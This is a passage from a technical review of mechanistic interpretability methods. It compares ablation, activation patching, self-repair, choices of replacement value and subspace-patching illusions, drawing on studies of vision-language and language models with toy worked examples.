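Blocking the direct route didn't ruin the answers, although it should have if recognition uses that route. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Salazar and colleagues blocked each link at all layers of Qwen3-VL-4B.

| Task and images | Image to last position | Image to question | Question to last position |
|---|---|---|---|
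| Recognition, shapes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relations, shapes | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Localisation, shapes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, photographs | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations, photographs | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localisation, photographs | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

Patching showed that recognition uses the direct route, yet knocking out that route hardly lowers accuracy. Salazar and colleagues attribute this to a fallback, in which the model takes the information from the question's tokens when the direct route is closed. A model can therefore normally use a link even if ablating it has little effect. They regard the fallback as a stronger form of the self-repair known from text-only models because it preserves nearly all of the accuracy.

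The fallback works only if the question's tokens contain information about the shape even when the model isn't using it. Salazar and colleagues tested this by giving the model an image of pure noise and patching in the question's states from a run with the real image. The model recognised every drawn shape and 81.9% of the objects in photographs. With a plain black or white image instead of noise, it recognised 91.7% of the objects in photographs. The question's tokens therefore also held information about the object in the earlier test, but the model relied on the image whenever the two conflicted.

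This partly reconciles the earlier studies. The patching results support Neo and colleagues on recognition and *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* on relations. The fallback also explains how a study based on knockouts could find the text-mediated route in every task. It doesn't explain why Neo and colleagues, according to Salazar and colleagues, saw performance drop when the last position couldn't attend to the image. Salazar and colleagues saw a gain of 1.4 points from this knockout on questions from Neo and colleagues' study, but they used a different model. Neo and colleagues used LLaVA, whose recognition Salazar and colleagues tested only on drawn shapes, where the knockout lowered performance by half a point.

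Image information may also reach the last position by a third route, through the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Salazar and colleagues neither patched nor blocked these markers. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, found that image information arrives at such tokens, including the word that introduces the model's reply, as well as at the last position. Some of what looks like direct reading could therefore pass through the markers, which would also explain why blocking the link from the image to the last position did no harm. Salazar and colleagues mention the markers as a possible reason why blocking the link from the question to the last position had so little effect, but the same doubt applies to the direct route from the image. Patching the question while the direct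 route is blocked would show whether the model has switched to the text.

The fallback doesn't work equally well in both directions or in every model. When Salazar and colleagues stopped the question's tokens in LLaVA-1.5 from attending to the image, recognition of drawn shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same accuracy as with no image, even though the direct route was still open. Some of this loss may come from text tokens having nowhere to put their attention, although that problem lowered LLaVA's score by only about five points in Fan and colleagues' experiments.

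Attention heads can also compensate for one another. Kim and colleagues replaced the image's keys and values with averages in LLaVA-1.5-7B, one head at a time. For 80% of the images, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the model's score for the right answer. They then ablated many heads at once, in random combinations, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the score from the set of heads left intact. Averaged over images, the formula explained more than 77% of the variance in each of ten models. A small set of heads was enough to restore most of the score, but they had to remove a much larger set to destroy it.

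### Looking at the image while answering

Most of these tests stop at the first word of the answer. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tracked how much the model still needs the image as it writes longer answers. They stopped the answer's tokens from attending to the image but kept every state the model had already computed, so it could still use the information that the question's tokens had collected from the image.

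The main model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, had to count objects of a given colour in drawn scenes, or things such as laptops in photographs. When it answered with only the number, hiding the image during the answer did not lower accuracy. Hiding the image from the question's tokens lowered accuracy only if this began below about layer 44 of 64 for the drawings, or about layer 24 for the photographs. By those layers, the question's tokens had apparently already received the information from the image that the task required.

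When the prompt told the model to reason step by step, hiding the image during the answer lowered accuracy on one set of drawings by 24 to 28 points, depending on the run's settings. Hiding it after 32 tokens of the answer still caused about two thirds of the loss seen near the start, and hiding it after 64 caused only a small loss. A model that received the same instruction but had to begin with the answer lost no accuracy, so the instruction alone didn't cause the loss. On the photographs, reasoning didn't improve accuracy, but it made the model depend on continued access to the image for answers it could otherwise have given without it.

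Osaka and colleagues suspected that this dependence lasts until the necessary facts are in the text. A list of every object's colour, shape and location removed the loss, though the list didn't give the count. The same list without the colours didn't remove the loss.

The model's own words seem to have the same effect. In another test, the model first named the quarter of a drawing that contained, say, the only red triangle, and then had to count the blue objects in that quarter. Osaka and colleagues hid the image at a different moment in each response. Hiding it just before the model first wrote the colour of one of the other objects lowered accuracy by 16.7 points, but hiding it once the text contained all the colours needed had no effect.

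Osaka and colleagues confirmed this with a form of patching, replacing the image's keys and values with those of a recoloured drawing with a different count. The model's answers shifted towards the new count if the swap came before it had written the colours, but not if it came afterwards. Recolouring an object elsewhere in the drawing had little effect, so the swap alone didn't cause the shift. However, the later swap also comes further into the response, when the model may already have determined its answer. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether writing the colours down is what makes the model stop depending on the image.

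The visible text isn't the only thing that matters. Osaka and colleagues took the first 64 tokens of responses and had the model continue from them, with the image either visible to the question's tokens or hidden from them. They then hid the image from the rest of the answer. With opening text from runs in which the question could see the image, accuracy fell as follows:

| Question's tokens during the replay | Image visible to the rest of the answer | Image hidden from the rest of the answer |
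|---|---|---|
| Could attend to the image | 87% | 81% |
| Could not | 80% | 66% |

The words were identical in both rows, so the smaller loss in the first must come from hidden states that the model had computed with access to the image. This fits the text-mediated route, in which the question's tokens hold visual information that isn't in the words themselves. The researchers tried this replay only with the Qwen model. In InternVL3-14B, blocking the question's tokens from accessing the image made the answer depend more on the image at early cut-off points, but the difference had largely disappeared at later ones.

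## How the experiments compare, and when their results mislead

The main experiments differ in which part of the network they changed and whether they let the network retrain afterwards. Both choices limit what we can conclude from the results.

| Study | Change | Where | Retraining | Measurement | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakshminarayanan and colleagues | Fix the input at ones, shuffle the gates | Weight network | Weights trained from scratch | Accuracy | The gates carry enough information to learn the task |
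| Göring and colleagues | Randomise magnitudes, keep signs | Every layer | None | Accuracy | In ResNet-18, the signs are enough for the existing weights |
| Veit and colleagues | Delete one residual block | Any depth | None | Error | Most single blocks are unnecessary while the others are intact |
| Csordás and colleagues | Skip one layer | Any depth | None | Change in what later layers add | On the prompts tested, upper layers depend little on one another |
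| Ben-Artzy and Schwartz | Freeze or scramble earlier tokens | From layer k up | None | Accuracy | Above some layer, the answer needs no more processing (freezing) or reading (scrambling) of the prompt |
| Oh and colleagues | Hide the prompt | Upper layers | With and without | Task scores | The model can learn to do without the prompt in its top quarter |
| Meng and colleagues | Corrupt the subject, restore one state | Any layer | None | Probability of the answer | The restored state is enough to bring back part of the answer |
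| Fan and colleagues | Discard the image tokens | From layer 26 of 32 up | None | Accuracy | Short answers don't need the image tokens there |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Remove the image tokens | Above a chosen layer | With and without | Quality of captions and answers | Captions can largely recover with training, chart reading much less |
| Salazar and colleagues | Patch the question's states | All layers | None | Which image the answer follows | The model follows this route when the two routes disagree |

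Most of these networks kept working as long as their later layers still had access to the input in some form. A skip connection, a frozen state or a set of gates can each provide that access, and removing a processing step then did little damage. The plain VGG network had no such route, and its performance collapsed. Cutting off access did more damage, especially to summaries and captions. Fine-tuning reduced the damage in both studies that tested the same cut with and without it.

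Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a lower layer of Llama considerably changed what later layers did, whereas removing a ResNet block usually had little effect on the final error, which is what Veit and colleagues measured. These results don't necessarily conflict, because later layers can change a lot while the network's answer stays the same.

### Two routes for one input

Suppose that the input is a positive number x, which reaches the last layer by two routes, as a and as b. The last layer outputs the larger of the two, which takes a single ReLU:

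output = b + max(0, a − b)

A second network outputs the smaller of a and b, computed as b − max(0, b − a). If x is 5, both networks output 5. The table shows what happens when we remove one or both routes by setting them to zero.

| Routes | Larger of the two | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 5 | 5 |
| a at zero | 5 | 0 |
| b at zero | 5 | 0 |
| Both at zero | 0 | 0 |

In the network that takes the larger number, the last layer receives the input by two routes. Removing either route alone leaves the output unchanged, but removing both changes it completely.

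Heimersheim and Nanda compare the two arrangements to OR and AND gates. Corrupting part of a clean run (noising) tests necessity, and restoring part of a corrupted run (denoising) tests sufficiency. With only two routes, both tests can produce the same run. If we set b to zero in a clean run, or restore a when both are corrupted, then a is clean and b is corrupted. In the first network, comparing this run with the clean output of 5 shows that b isn't necessary, and comparing it with the corrupted output of 0 shows that a is sufficient.

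Deleting a block, scrambling a prompt and discarding image tokens all test whether the network needs what they remove. If the removal has no effect, the network may not use what was removed, or it may have the same information elsewhere.

Restoring has a different weakness. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a unit in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when it receives both words. Corrupting the head, the unit or either word breaks the answer, so corrupting one part at a time finds them all. Restoring one part at a time finds only the unit, because its clean output already combines both words, while the head's clean output is useless if "Peace" is still corrupted. A successful restoration therefore shows where the necessary information has been combined, but not how it got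 there. To trace the steps, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, in which a patched component can affect only one chosen component above it.

When an experiment measures accuracy, layers that make separate contributions can look like duplicates. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points before the softmax, and two layers contribute 2 points each. Removing either layer leaves a lead of 1, so the answer doesn't change. Removing both puts the wrong answer ahead, although neither layer duplicated the other. This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the lead itself, called the logit difference. But the logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that damages the model indiscriminately may lower the wrong answer's score and look like a partial restoration.

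A network can also use a route that it doesn't need, as Salazar and colleagues found when blocking the direct route from the image left recognition intact. They recommend patching to establish which route a model normally uses. But patching one route makes it conflict with the other, and the outcome may depend on the values. In the network that takes the larger number, the output follows b if we patch b with 7, but follows a if we patch b with 3. The network treats both routes alike, but we might infer from either patch alone that it uses only one.

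### When later layers compensate

In this example, the second route is there from the start. Ablating part of a trained language model can also change what its later layers do, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues measured this in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct and total effects on the score of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score. The total effect is the change in the score when they replaced that output with outputs from other prompts and let the later layers respond.

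For most layers and prompts, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect, though we would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more than usual. Late MLPs, which often lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23, a straight line relating the response to the direct effect explained 92% of the variance.

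Earlier research suggested that models learn self-repair from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so its self-repair must have another cause. McGrath and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may occasionally break parts of a network, which would favor robustness in a similar way, but they haven't tested this.

The response of the late MLPs may not be a repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a component that adds x to a score and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. If x is 10, the two together add 3. Ablating the earlier component removes both the 10 and the subtraction of 7, so the score falls by only 3. The usual measure counts the other 7 points as repaired damage, even though no other component has taken over the task and there is no second copy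 of the information.

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. It was common in later layers but varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the network overcompensated, and the correct word scored higher without the head than with it.

Part of the response comes from simple rescaling. Before making a prediction, a transformer divides its final hidden state by a number S, which is proportional to the state's length. Ablating a head usually makes the state shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains gets larger. If no other component responds, the score of the right answer changes by

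(S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the score is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the score by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough.

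A few MLP units account for much of the remaining response. The final MLP in Llama-7B has 11,008 units, yet in over 40% of cases the unit that compensated most offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The units differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no unit ranked among the top ten compensating units on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Switching off a fixed set of units would therefore not prevent self-repair.

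Layers counteract one another even when nothing has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exact opposites. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When the contribution was removed, the next layer could even add something similar to what was missing, mostly in the earlier layers.

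If layer 11 normally cancels part of what layer 10 adds, skipping layer 10 will change layer 11's contribution, even if layer 11 builds no new feature from layer 10's output. Large layer-skipping effects in the lower half of Llama are therefore weaker evidence of a hierarchy than they seem. But Patrawala and colleagues found this cancellation only between adjacent layers, so it can't directly explain effects on more distant ones.

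### Choosing a replacement value

Replacing a component's output can do damage beyond deleting information. Suppose a component outputs 9 for half of all inputs and 11 for the other half. The next layer subtracts 10 and uses the result, −1 or +1, as weak evidence for one of two answers. If we replace the component's output with its mean, 10, the result is 0 and the evidence is gone. If we replace it with zero, the result is −10, which is ten times as strong as any evidence the layer received in training. If we replace it with the output for a random other input, the evidence has normal strength but favors the wrong answer half of the time.

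Replacing a component's output with its mean can also mislead, because the mean may be a value that no input produces. For example, if a component outputs −1 or +1 equally often, its mean is 0, which can disrupt a later layer that relies on the output's magnitude always being 1.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information deletion and the additional damage spoofing. Spoofing occurs when the replacement makes the model treat the input as a different one, or contradicts what other components have computed. To reduce spoofing as far as possible, they look for the constant that does the least damage:

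a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

M(x) is the intact model's prediction for input x, M(x, a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. The constant a that minimizes the average of L over inputs does the least average damage of any replacement chosen without regard to the input. A random replacement can't do less, because its damage is an average over its possible values, and an average can't be lower than the minimum.

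Li and Janson tested this on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 Small, using the task where the model must choose between two names. The table compares the damage from the optimal constant with that from other replacements, for the median component. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components agrees with the ranking from a matched prompt, which has the same wording but different names.

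| Replacement | Optimal constant's damage as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with matched prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Value from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Value from a matched prompt | 88.9% | 1 |

For a typical component, almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation therefore came from the inserted zeros rather than the loss of information. This effect, called spoofing, still accounted for about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation.

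Replacing a component with the optimal constant may understate the component's normal role. The constant is chosen to keep the prediction intact, which favours values that let the rest of the network compensate. The experiment therefore measures how well the model could do without the component, as Li and Janson intended, rather than what the component does in an ordinary run.

The choice of replacement also affects larger searches for the components behind a behaviour. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zero ablation is so disruptive that a reduced model needs more components to perform well than it does with mean ablation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes optimal ablation in such searches, starting each replacement constant at the component's mean and adjusting it for up to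 1,000 training steps.

Finding that a replacement does no harm is more convincing when the replacement is harsh. Where answers survived the noise that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used, the model clearly didn't need the earlier tokens, but where accuracy fell, the noise itself may have caused part of the damage. The same problem affects causal tracing, where Zhang and Nanda found that adding noise gave different results from substituting another subject.

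Even normal values can combine into an abnormal state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with states that fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues also examined three common intervention methods, and all of them moved states away from their normal distribution.

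Whether abnormal states matter depends on the claim being tested. A change that has no effect on any later layer can't affect the output. But a change can also produce the expected answer by activating a pathway that no ordinary input uses, and it may alter other behaviour that the experimenter doesn't test. Grant and colleagues added a penalty for abnormal states when training one of these interventions on a 7-billion-weight model. The penalty made the states more normal without changing the intervention's accuracy. They consider this a first step, because the penalty reduces harmless and harmful changes alike.

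### Patching a single direction

The risk is greater when researchers patch only part of a hidden state and use training to choose that part. To patch along a single direction v, a vector of length 1, they compute

h_new = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

where h_A is the state they copy from and h_B the one they change. Distributed alignment search trains v so that the patch changes the output as intended.

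Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can succeed with a direction the network doesn't normally use. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden units, (x, 0, x), and computes

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. Unit h₁ also holds the input but does not affect the output. Unit h₂ is always 0, although changing it could change the output.

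If the input is 1 and we patch in the state for an input of 5 along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would for an input of 5, even though h₃ hasn't changed. The patch activates h₂ because the inputs differ in h₁ and v has components along both h₁ and h₂.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small while looking for where the model represents the order of the two names. Patching a learned direction in one MLP's hidden units reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching all of that MLP's hidden units increased the preference by 8%. Changes along at least 2,304 of the 3,072 hidden dimensions don't affect the MLP's output. When the researchers removed the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions, patching it reduced the preference by only 13.5%. In the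 residual stream, patching a learned direction and patching the whole state both reversed the model's average preference, and further tests supported the view that this direction represents the order of the names.

They also showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a weight edit of the kind ROME makes. An edit can therefore succeed by activating an unused pathway. This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits work in layers where causal tracing shows little effect.

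Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that removing the ignored part of a direction is a poor test, because h₃ fails it too. The direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights ignore, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching only the second part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

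This calculation leaves a vector shorter than 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, makes the output 5 again. But the misleading direction then also gives 5, because with a single output, removing the ignored part of either direction leaves the same line. The test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, so Wu and colleagues are right to doubt it here, though their 20% figure isn't a good reason to. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating its hidden units can swap the roles of the two directions.

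Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, although the model normally gets 91.6% right. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a component that shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the prediction on its own. The stronger evidence is that patching the whole MLP had no such effect, so the learned direction doesn't show what the MLP as a whole contributes in an ordinary run.

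*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns this comparison into a general check. It proves that if we divide a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole state. In the toy network, the effects are +4 for the misleading direction, −4 for the perpendicular direction (1/√2, −1/√2, 0), and +4 for h₃. They add up to 4, the effect of changing the input from 1 to 5. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together have an opposite effect. By this rule, patching the rest of the MLP in GPT-2 shifts the output by about 55 percentage points in the opposite direction.

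The training objective can favour directions that have a larger effect on the output than replacing the input does. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, intervening on a learned direction just before the output changed the model's answer on a sentiment task three times as much as replacing the entire input did. The objective used to learn that direction rewarded ever larger effects. When only the objective was changed, so that training aimed to match the effect of replacing the input, the learned effect came close to that target across 14 models.

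The effect of a learned patch can therefore be compared with the effect of patching the whole state, much as Gahtan and colleagues provide a reference value for effective depth. This problem doesn't arise in most experiments in the opening table, because they change whole states or layers and don't train the intervention. Amnesic probing does select directions, but by what a probe can predict from them rather than by their effect on the output.

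### Retraining answers a different question

Researchers can train a patch without changing the network they are studying, because the patch is part of the intervention. Retraining the network does change it, so Li and Janson require everything except the ablated component to stay fixed.

Suppose a network again receives x as both a and b, but outputs 1 × a + 0 × b. It doesn't use b, so setting a to zero reduces the output to zero. If we keep a at zero and retrain the output weights, the weight on b rises from 0 to 1 and the network outputs x again, but it now relies on information that the original network didn't use.

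Success after retraining shows only that the information was available and that the network could learn to use it. The same limit applies to the experiments with a constant input. An ordinary classifier need not rely on its gates alone, and Göring and colleagues' plain ReLU network did not do so with its existing weights.

As with the copied gates, retraining adds information from the training examples. A vision-language model that has no access to the image might learn which answers are common and improve by guessing them. A useful control would be to train a second network the same way but with an uninformative image, and to count only the difference in performance between the two as evidence that image information was available.

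Combining both versions of an experiment narrows the possible explanations:

| Without retraining | After retraining | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The network doesn't need what the experiment removed, though it may normally use it |
| Fails | Works | The network relied on it or couldn't handle the replacement, but the task doesn't require it |
| Fails | Fails | The rest of the network lacks the information, or can't learn to process it |

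When replacing a state makes the network fail, the network may have been using the information in that state, or the replacement itself may have caused the failure. Patching can help to separate these explanations. If a state from a similar prompt changes the answer to the one appropriate for that prompt, the network was probably using the information. If only noise or zeros cause a failure, the replacement itself is more likely to be the cause.

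Failure after retraining doesn't prove that information is missing, either. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning couldn't make up for hiding the prompt from the upper half of Llama, but the lower 16 layers may have held all the necessary facts and been too few to combine them. Training the model longer, or adding layers to the lower half, would help distinguish missing information from insufficient processing.
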